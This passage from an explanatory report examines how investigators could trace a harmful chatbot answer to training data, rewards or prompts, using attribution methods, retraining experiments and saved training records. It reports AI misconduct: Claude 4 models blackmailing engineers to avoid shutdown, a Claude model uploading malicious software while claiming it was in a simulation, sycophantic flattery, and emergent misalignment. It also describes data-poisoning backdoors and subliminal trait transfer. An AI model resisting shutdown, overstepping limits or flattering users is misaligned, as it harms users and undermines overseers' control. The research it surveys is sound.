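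Facts were harder to isolate. A model trained on Wikipedia learned only 20.5% of the facts that had reasonably good support in its corpus, and removing the supporting sentences from the training data lowered that by just 3.2 percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore examined only the facts that the model trained on the full data had learned and the model trained on the filtered data had not. This left 261 facts for Wikipedia and 52 for a broader collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

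They then scored a sample of about 5 million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, ranking each sentence by how much more it supported the correct version than the incorrect one. The table shows what share of the ten top-ranked sentences had the target property, for the best method on the largest models and for BM25, an ordinary keyword search.

| Property | Example | Best attribution method | Keyword search |
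|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | "There are few cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, broad collection | "Paris is in France" | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | 26% | Worse |

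Keyword search did perfectly on reflexive pronouns because the two test sentences differ in one word, and it only had to find that word. K-FAC was the most consistent attribution method and did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest.

Many of the other 65% of ranked sentences could plausibly have helped the model less directly. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help it learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks more like a flaw in the method. These fragments probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name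 great weight in a very short text.

The test also depended on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For reflexives and for words that need a negative, ranking the training data by the correct sentence alone did not work well enough. In the warfarin case, an expert could compare "a short course is fine" with "do not take both", but other wordings might produce a different ranking.

These models are small by current standards, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once, so the percentages could change with a different random start. The study also left out unrolling methods. It is still the most direct evidence of whether influence functions find the data behind something a model learned in pretraining, and its results varied greatly between properties.

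### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

The earlier test of TrackStar by Chang and colleagues covered more data and helps explain the weak results for facts. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, then searched all 365 million passages for the sources of about 5,400 factual answers. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the answers, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

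To get closer to measuring causation, the researchers then gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the answer rose. Passages retrieved by TrackStar raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages from keyword search. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose. So the passage that looks like the source to a human reader is often not the one that affects the model most. However, adding a training step at the end may not show what would have happened if the passage had been left out from the start.

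Some of the retrieved passages were indirectly relevant. For a question about a man's native language, the top result said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other passages had no apparent connection to the question. For a question about where Cadillac was founded, the top result was a podcast announcement about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*.

Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, which are the closest equivalent to the dangerous drug advice. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the wrong answer, though many of those answers were right in another sense. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom rather than Australia, but both countries have one. More often, the top passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from loose associations.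 If the chatbot's advice was such a guess, the training data may not contain any document that gives that advice.

The closest thing to a test on a commercial product is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and applied EK-FAC to 5 million documents sampled from their pretraining data. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, which may explain the difference.

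For simple mathematics problems, the most influential documents almost never contained the answer, even when it was in the sample. Instead, they showed how to solve that type of problem, for instance with computer code for finding the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to influence many different questions. When a model gives advice about combining two drugs, it might be repeating a claim from the thread, or it might be applying a general habit, learned from thousands of pages, of calling short courses of common painkillers safe. In the second case, no single page would have had much influence on the advice.

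Ruis and colleagues calculated influence only for pretraining data, not for post-training examples. That was sensible for their questions, but in the man's case it would leave out the reward for reassuring answers. The formula also fits rewards badly, because the model generates its own answers during reward training, so changing one early example can change what it later produces and gets rewarded for. An attribution score also won't measure the effect of a system prompt or a page found by live search.

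The size of pretraining datasets is a serious but not hopeless obstacle. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. TrackStar is more practical because it builds a reusable index, which took 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 would need about 8,000 terabytes, which a large developer could store. Computing the gradients would cost more than storing the index.

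### Duplicates and the "but for" test

A harmful claim on the web usually appears more than once, and repetition causes problems for both the attribution methods and the definition behind them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. With one document per fact, a popular method called TRAK recovered the right source about 90% of the time. With 50, it recovered fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

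Part of the cause is that the usual training gradient for a word contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99 at the crucial word, the gradient there is a hundredth of what it would be without the factor. The method then averages this small gradient with those of hundreds of irrelevant words in the same document. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring words. On their invented facts, these changes raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

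That is a large improvement from two simple changes, although the answers in their test were only one token long. In a separate test on real facts, they retrained the model without the top-ranked documents. Its accuracy fell by 46% when the documents were ranked by EK-FAC with both changes, compared with 30% for the standard version. Scores from the standard methods may therefore have missed much of the relevant data.

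A perfect estimate would still run into a problem with the definition. Suppose the warfarin thread appears on the original forum and in a newsletter, and that training produces these results:

| Copies in the training data | Probability of the bad advice |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Forum only | 80% |
| Newsletter only | 80% |
| Both | 82% |

When the training data contains both copies, deleting either one lowers the probability of the advice by only 2 percentage points, but deleting both lowers it by 77. Under a "but for" test applied to each document separately, neither the forum nor the newsletter would count as a cause of the advice, although the thread plainly caused it.

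Lawyers have long faced this difficulty in cases where two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. American courts commonly treat both fires as causes, even though the house would still have burned if one had never started. An attribution score has no such exception built in, so an expert has to choose which documents to remove together.

The right group of documents to test depends on whose conduct is in question. The injured man is suing the developer, which chose to include both copies, so it makes sense to ask what would have happened if the developer had filtered out all unreliable advice about mixing drugs. The forum's owner might want to know the effect of the forum copy alone, for example in a dispute over payment for training data. A safety investigator would probably start with decisions that someone could have made differently, such as the choice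 of a filter or dataset, and test the documents each decision let through.

The effect of one cause can also depend on another. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad advice 80% of the time if it was both trained on the thread and rewarded for reassuring answers, but 5% of the time with only one or neither. Removing either cause lowers the probability by 75 percentage points, and so does removing both. The two separate effects add up to 150 points, twice the total change, so treating them as shares of responsibility would be a mistake.

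Most attribution methods score a group of documents by adding up its members' scores, which ignores both kinds of interaction. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, note that this can count near-duplicates repeatedly, so a list of the ten most influential documents might be ten copies of one. They propose scoring the group as a whole, by how much more uncertain the model's prediction would become without it. This handles duplicates better, but it measures lost information, and a court will usually want to know whether the model would have given different advice without those documents.

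### Attribution scores as expert evidence

Litigation is already one motive for this research. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) cites the copyright lawsuits over AI image generators as a reason to adapt K-FAC to those systems. Rule 702 has no special test for attribution, so a US judge would apply the general factors when deciding whether to admit such evidence.

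The methods can be tested. An expert can delete the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour changes, as Yu and colleagues did. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on a 7-billion-weight model, using the data from its later training, and found that removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Peer review shouldn't be an obstacle either, since leading conferences have published several of the methods.

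The error rate is a much bigger problem. A judge would want to know how often a method attributes an answer to a document whose removal would not have changed it. None of the studies above measures that for medical advice from a commercial chatbot. The rates they do report depend heavily on the task. In the same model, the rate was 86% for one grammatical pattern and 30% for another. An expert who cited the 86% figure to support a claim about drug advice would be making the kind of leap from data to opinion that the rule is meant to stop.

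There are also no settled standards for running the analysis. The expert must choose a method, a damping constant, the wording of the answer and how many words to count in each document, and each choice can change the ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well on their scores, but methods that used different kinds had low agreement. Two competent experts could therefore give a jury very different lists of influential documents, and either side could try several methods and present only the most favourable result. A judge could limit this by requiring the experts to state their method before they see any results.

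Researchers widely use influence functions to explore what a model may have learned from, but that is different from general acceptance of them as proof of what caused a particular answer. Yu and colleagues urge caution in high-stakes uses, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

A judge should therefore probably exclude an expert's opinion that the thread caused the advice if it rests only on a score. The opinion would be easier to defend if the expert had used attribution to choose a group of suspect documents and then tested that group by retraining. The man's lawyers could still use a high score to decide what to ask for next, because evidence doesn't have to be admissible at trial to be open to discovery.

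Data attribution requires far more access than a search of the corpus. The man's expert would need the model's weights and the training text to compute gradients, along with enough computing power to run the model over a large sample of that text. An exact unrolling method would also require the starting weights, the training settings and the order in which the data was used in training. Only the developer would have all of these, and it may not have kept them.

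## Can retraining and internal investigation explain a behaviour better?

A developer can test an attribution score directly by retraining the model without the suspect data and comparing the results. The same experiment works for removing a reward, whose influence attribution methods measure badly.

Suppose the injured man's lawyers suspect the reward for reassuring answers. The developer trains several models with the reward and several without it, keeping everything else the same except the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Each model gets its own seed. The developer then asks every model the same 1,000 questions about combining medicines and counts the unsafe answers. If the models trained with the reward reliably give more unsafe answers, the reward is the cause, since it is the only systematic difference between the two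 groups. An expert can defend that conclusion without a theory of how the model's weights store information.

### How many runs it takes

Models trained the same way still differ by chance, so the comparison needs several in each group. The number depends on *σ*, the standard deviation of the unsafe-answer rate among models trained the same way, and on *δ*, the true difference between the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs per group is about

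*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)².

If the rate varies by 1 percentage point from run to run, the formula gives:

| True difference | Runs per group | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 8 |
| 1 point | 16 | 32 |
| Half a point | 63 | 126 |
| A tenth of a point | 1,570 | 3,140 |

These numbers are slightly optimistic because they assume the developer already knows how much runs vary. If it has to estimate the variation from the same few models, detecting a 2-point difference takes about six runs per group. The test also adds noise. If about 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, a test of 1,000 answers will typically be off by about 0.7 points. That alone would raise the number of runs needed from four to six. Asking 10,000 questions nearly removes this problem and costs far less than training more models.

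The man's own chatbot shouldn't count as one of the runs with the reward. It came to the lawyers' attention because it gave bad advice, so it may well be worse than a typical model trained the same way.

### Cheaper versions of the experiment

Pretraining a leading model eight times would be out of proportion to almost any lawsuit. Cheaper versions of the experiment exist, but each relies on an assumption that the other side can challenge.

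The developer can train smaller models, but this assumes that the effect doesn't depend on size, which can be wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, and it began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no such effect in ordinary conversation, so an expert who had tested only that model would have wrongly ruled out the data as the cause.

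Another option is to start both groups from the same checkpoint and add the suspect data to only one of them. This avoids repeating the training before the checkpoint, but it assumes that the cause came later. If the model had already trained on the warfarin thread by then, both groups will show its effect, and the thread will wrongly appear to have made no difference. Both groups also share any quirks of that checkpoint, so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

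Repeating only post-training is the most practical way to test the effect of the reward, but it can only test explanations that lie in post-training. If the forum thread was in the pretraining data, this method can't show what effect it had, because every retrained model starts from the same pretrained weights.

Finally, the developer can train an existing model further on better examples and see whether the behaviour stops. This is often the cheapest experiment, but it only tests whether better examples fix the behaviour, and they may do so even if a lack of them didn't cause it.

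### Undoing a change

Developers have publicly explained several embarrassing failures, mostly without retraining models. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's "early assessment" of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

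Restoring the old version was a decent test of whether the update caused the flattery. The flattery arrived with the update, and the earlier version was more balanced, so the update as a whole was almost certainly the cause. It is much less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI describes offline tests, trials with a small number of users and the impressions of expert testers, some of whom had felt that the model was slightly off. But none of its release tests specifically measured flattery, and it published no comparison of the update with and without the ratings reward. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would require eight versions, or 32 post-training runs if each version were trained four times. OpenAI tentatively suggested that user ratings played a role, which is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the company's own account.

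A system prompt is much easier to investigate, because an engineer can delete a line and rerun the model within minutes. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot that was "independent of the underlying language model" and had been active for 16 hours, according to its statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The update was meant to make Grok act more like a human, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

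xAI also said that it had run ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, and had traced the posts to three lines of instructions. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Ablation was the right experiment, but xAI's statement gave no results, so outsiders could not see how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, offered a broader explanation. A few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Czopek thought Grok's training had probably also contributed. Both accounts could be right. If xAI's tests were sound, the instructions triggered the posts, but a differently trained model might not have praised Hitler when given the same instructions. xAI could have tested this by giving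 the instructions to several other models.

### Tracing goblins to a reward

OpenAI investigated a less serious problem more thoroughly. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When the habit grew stronger in a later model, OpenAI examined ordinary traffic and found that "Nerdy", an optional personality, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

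That alone did not show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language. So OpenAI compared answers that its models had given to the same task during reward training. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. During training, both words also became more common in answers generated without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers generated with it. A search of the sample conversations used to train GPT-5.5 found many more mentions of goblins. OpenAI thinks that models learned the habit from the reward and then wrote training examples that reinforced it.

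This explanation is far better documented than the ones for GPT-4o and Grok, and it depended on OpenAI having kept its models' answers from training. OpenAI came close to observing directly that the reward favoured goblins. It inferred that this reward spread goblins to ordinary conversations from the two rates rising together, but some other change in training could have raised both. OpenAI doesn't report comparing a model trained with the reward to one trained without it. Goblin mentions did fall after it retired the Nerdy personality, but retiring it also removed the playful prompt. All the figures are OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check them without the training data.

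### Comparisons that left the cause uncertain

Anthropic has gone further in testing explanations by training models, with mixed results. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether post-training had encouraged this or had merely failed to correct something learned in pretraining. They further trained a pretrained model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements survived later reward training, which suggested that the rewards weren't the problem. The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible.

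Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a bolder claim that Anthropic made on X. The company believed that the "original source" of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Some indirect evidence supports this. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved much worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if it were continuing a story about some other machine. But adding stories about good AI doesn't show how text about evil AI affected the model. A direct test would require pretraining a model without that text.

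A more serious case began with cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs while repeatedly describing its environment as a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. After rerunning parts of the transcript with altered evidence, it concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

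*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that when researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. With Mythos 5, a closer look made the behaviour seem worse and turned up another incident. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some with internet access, including one in which an earlier model had attacked real systems. A second scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

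Anthropic then looked for the cause in training. An automatic classifier found mild versions of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early reward-training episodes and 2.0% of the late ones. Biased reasoning should have become more common if the rewards had encouraged it, so the decline is reasonable evidence that the rewards weren't the cause. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear how closely the mild version relates to the severe one.

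Anthropic also had something close to a retraining experiment. Before release, it trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. It had also changed a reward in that version to discourage unnecessary questions, so even a clear difference in test scores would not have isolated the effect of the exercises.

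A difference within the usual variation between runs doesn't rule out a real effect, because a comparison of two single runs can easily miss one. If runs vary by 1 point, such a comparison would miss a true 2-point worsening about seven times out of ten.

After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through reward training and trained a new branch with a wider range of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new branch averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the checkpoint. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it found no single root cause. The comparison covered 12 test scenarios and apparently only one training run per branch, so it shows that these two models differ, but not how much of the difference is due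 to chance.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR had explained in July 2026 how outside researchers could conduct such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and for the most thorough work they would retrain models with parts of the data removed.

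A retraining experiment also depends on knowing how the original training worked. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the models' written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Anyone who had repeated that training from the intended design, rather than the code that ran, would have tested a different procedure.

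### Why reading the data may not reveal its effect

Before running an experiment, a developer needs a suspected cause to test. Reading the training data is an obvious way to find one, but data can have effects that its content doesn't suggest.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, supplied without any warning to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers said that AI should enslave humans. Training on flawed code did not have this effect when the request explained that the code was for a computer security class. A careful reviewer would have found the security flaws in the examples but would have been unlikely to predict the answers about enslavement.

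Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The effect varies between questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which answers would be misaligned. The effect therefore depends partly on the model, and a reviewer who reads only the training data would miss part of the explanation.

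Training text can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reviewer would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed between models in the same way. The transfer generally failed when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers carried a pattern specific to that model rather than a hidden message about owls. A developer that trains on text from an older model may therefore learn more about the text's effects from knowing which model wrote it than from reading it.

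Harmful data can also be extremely rare. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If 250 were hidden in a corpus of 5 billion documents, a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them 99.5% of the time. An indexed search would find them quickly, but only if the engineer already knew the phrase.

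Screening the data with software doesn't fully solve the problem either. Cloud and colleagues also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, in their misalignment test, but the second model still became misaligned. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### A stage, a dataset or a document

A developer that kept its checkpoints can already answer some questions about a whole training stage without retraining, by giving the same test to the checkpoints from before and after it. If 2% of answers contain unsafe drug advice before reward training and 12% do after, the increase happened during that stage. Random variation between training runs doesn't matter, because the question is only about this run. Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5 allow such a comparison. Biased reasoning was more severe at the mid-training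 checkpoint than in the released model, so the second half of reward training probably didn't introduce it.

That locates a change without identifying what caused it. For a dataset or reward used in post-training, a large developer could afford the eight to twelve training runs needed to detect an effect of a couple of percentage points. Suppose models trained with the reward for reassuring answers give unsafe advice 12% of the time, and models trained without it 5% of the time. If the reward never prevents unsafe advice, 7 of every 12 unsafe answers, or 58%, would not have occurred without it. That would satisfy the civil standard of more likely than not, provided the test questions resembled the man's. For a pretraining dataset, the evidence will usually come from smaller models or a late checkpoint, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it applies to the full model.

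The effect of a single document is usually too small to measure. If the warfarin thread raised the rate of unsafe advice by a tenth of a percentage point, detecting that would take more than 3,000 runs. The exceptions are documents with a large and distinctive effect, such as the only source of an unusual claim or a small group like the 250 planted documents. A few runs would confirm their effect, once somebody suspected them. Unless the thread is one of these exceptions, the man's lawyers would do better to ask for an experiment on the reward than on the thread.

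## What would have to be recorded during training to answer later questions?

Most experiments that could settle a causal question need material that a developer can save only during training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the core of this material a training transcript. It consists of the settings and random seed, the batches of data in order, and the checkpoints. Shavit wanted governments to be able to tell whether a large training run had broken agreed rules. Someone investigating a harmful answer would also need to know what the developer filtered out, what it rewarded and who approved each step.

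### The records each question needs

| Question | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Membership | Source, date, version and licence of each dataset; a copy of the training text |
| Processing | Each version of the filters and what it removed; the order in which the run used the examples |
| Cause | Code, settings and random seeds; checkpoints; reward models and other graders; the model's attempts during reward training, with their scores; system prompts with their dates |
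| Decision | Evaluation results, including those of versions the company never released; approvals, with names and reasons |

In the warfarin case, the man's lawyers could learn from the dataset records whether the developer collected the forum thread, and from whom. The filter records would need more than version numbers for an engineer to see which copies of the thread survived. It would be enough to save one line for each rejected page, with its place in the crawl and which filter rejected it. If a filter removed only parts of a page, the developer would also have to record which parts.

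A log of the order in which the model saw its training examples is useful when combined with checkpoints. If a developer saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints over 15 trillion tokens, they are 15 billion tokens apart, or about 15 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. If unsafe advice about painkillers increases sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, the log narrows the search from 15 billion documents to 15 million, and searching those for "warfarin" might leave few enough to read. The log would help much less if the advice worsened gradually over the whole run.

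The developer needs to keep both the reward scores and the grader that produced them. An engineer could pull out every attempt that dealt with combining drugs and check whether the reassuring ones scored higher, much as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. The engineer could then run the saved grader on new answers to see which kinds it scores higher. If the grader was another company's model, that company may have withdrawn it by the time of the lawsuit, leaving only the saved scores as evidence.

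The company has to record the version of the code that actually ran, as Anthropic's accidental exposure of written reasoning showed. It also needs to know which model version and system prompt produced the man's conversation, so it should attach both to the conversation log.

The record of an approval can be as short as "Raised the weight on the reassurance reward because users rated cautious medical answers as unhelpful", with a name, a date and a link to the test results. This would answer much of the decision question. Without it, lawyers would have to reconstruct the reason from messages and memories.

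### What the records cost to keep

A full checkpoint is much larger than the model itself. In a common arrangement, the training program stores each weight in 2 bytes, a more precise copy in 4 bytes, and two running averages that guide the weight's adjustments in 4 bytes each. At 14 bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights needs 5.6 terabytes per checkpoint. The 2-byte weights alone take 0.8 terabytes and are enough to test the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved, but not to resume training faithfully.

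The estimates below are for such a model, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They are based on monthly prices of $20 per terabyte for ordinary cloud storage and $1 per terabyte for the slowest archives, which are roughly the large providers' list prices. Retrieving data from an archive costs extra.

| Record | Size | Ordinary storage, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence the run used at each step | 15 GB | $4 | Under $1 |
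| Which documents each sequence contains | 360 GB | $86 | $4 |
| Rejected web pages, with the filter responsible | 5 TB | $1,200 | $60 |
| A billion reward-training answers of 10,000 tokens | 40 TB | $9,600 | $480 |
| The training text, as tokens | 60 TB | $14,400 | $720 |
| 1,000 checkpoints, weights only | 800 TB | $192,000 | $9,600 |
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 5,600 TB | $1,344,000 | $67,200 |

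The log of sequences is tiny because 15 trillion tokens make only 1.8 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens, and an 8-byte number can identify each one. A developer can also avoid storing the list. The *SwaFlow* project computes its data order from a seed, so anyone with the seed, the build plan and the same version of the corpus can regenerate it. The figure for rejected pages assumes 20 bytes for each of 250 billion pages, about as many as Ai2 discarded for Olmo 3. The records of rejected pages are useful only while the original crawl exists.

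Keeping everything in the table except the checkpoints in ordinary storage costs about $25,000 a year. Code, settings, prompts, test results and approvals add little. A developer that spends millions on a training run can't plausibly say it deleted these records to save money. Reward-training answers are a partial exception, because some may contain users' conversations that the company has promised to delete.

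Developers need a rule for retaining checkpoints. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for this model. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, the final run takes 25 million chip-hours. *Olmo 3* prices an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip at $2, so the run would cost about $50 million. Keeping all 1,000 full checkpoints for a year would add 2.7% to that cost in ordinary storage, or 0.13% in an archive. Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and archiving would add well under 1%.

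Storing checkpoints costs more relative to training for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. If the model used 20 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time, training would cost about $2.5 million, but the checkpoints would stay the same size. A year of ordinary storage would then cost more than half as much as the training run, though archival storage would still cost under 3% as much.

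Suppose the developer of the $50 million model keeps only 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. To recreate the model at a point between two of them, an engineer must retrain from the earlier one, at an average cost of about $1.25 million. With 1,000 checkpoints, the average is $25,000. Archiving the other 980 costs about $66,000 a year, so it pays for itself if the chance of needing such a rerun is above roughly 5% a year. A developer might reasonably think it is less likely than that to need a rerun itself, but it has little reason to count the benefit to an outside investigator.

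A sensible rule would therefore be to keep full checkpoints from the start and end of every stage, and from every point at which the developer changed the data, code or reward. The developer would archive the other checkpoints for a fixed period, then delete them or keep only their weights. Developers already save checkpoints to restart training after a crash, so most of the extra cost would be for storing them longer.

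### Why a rerun can give different weights

Even with all these records, an engineer who repeated the training run would probably get a slightly different model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware and software. The resulting small differences affect every later adjustment of the weights, so the gap between the two runs grows.

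*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Two makes of chip can generate different random numbers from the same seed. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Ordinary data-loading software may also load the examples in a different order if the number of machines changes, so a seed alone does not always fix the data order.

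Engineers can fix some of this easily. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of the company's chips, distinguishes a run that follows the same course on the same hardware and software from one that matches bit for bit. The first needs only fixed seeds, but the second requires developers to control far more. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested finished models and got identical results after fixing the chip model, the versions of all the software, the number format and the way the chips shared each calculation. A few models that used compact integer formats still varied. A training-run record should include all four conditions, and preferably a copy of the software, because a library from 2026 may be hard to find in 2032.

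Donaghy and colleagues went further and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step exactly, even on a different make of chip. They computed every sum in a fixed order and kept the data order the same regardless of the number of machines. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, about 800 in all, and published the full dataset of 450 billion tokens. A person with one consumer graphics card can replay a single step that originally ran on 48 data-centre chips.

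The method made training about five times slower than ordinary optimised software, and nearly seven times slower when it also computed a fingerprint of the model at every step. It used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, which made the model's predictions somewhat worse than those of a 16-bit version trained on the same data. At five times the computing time, the $50 million run would cost $250 million. Courts and regulators are unlikely to demand that expense today, although the slowdown may shrink as the software improves.

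In reward training, developers usually generate the model's answers with one program and adjust its weights with another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two programs can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same text. The model then learns from answers generated with different probabilities than the training program would assign, and a log from only one program would not show the difference. The paper's method makes the two sets of probabilities identical.

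Such exactness now slows models down less than it did. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got one model to produce identical text 1,000 times in a row in 2025, but the model lost about 61.5% of its speed. Another team reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the method to reward training. The setup still requires care. vLLM's software guide, *Reproducibility*, tells users to remove one package and set several options by name before a reward-training experiment will repeat bit for bit.

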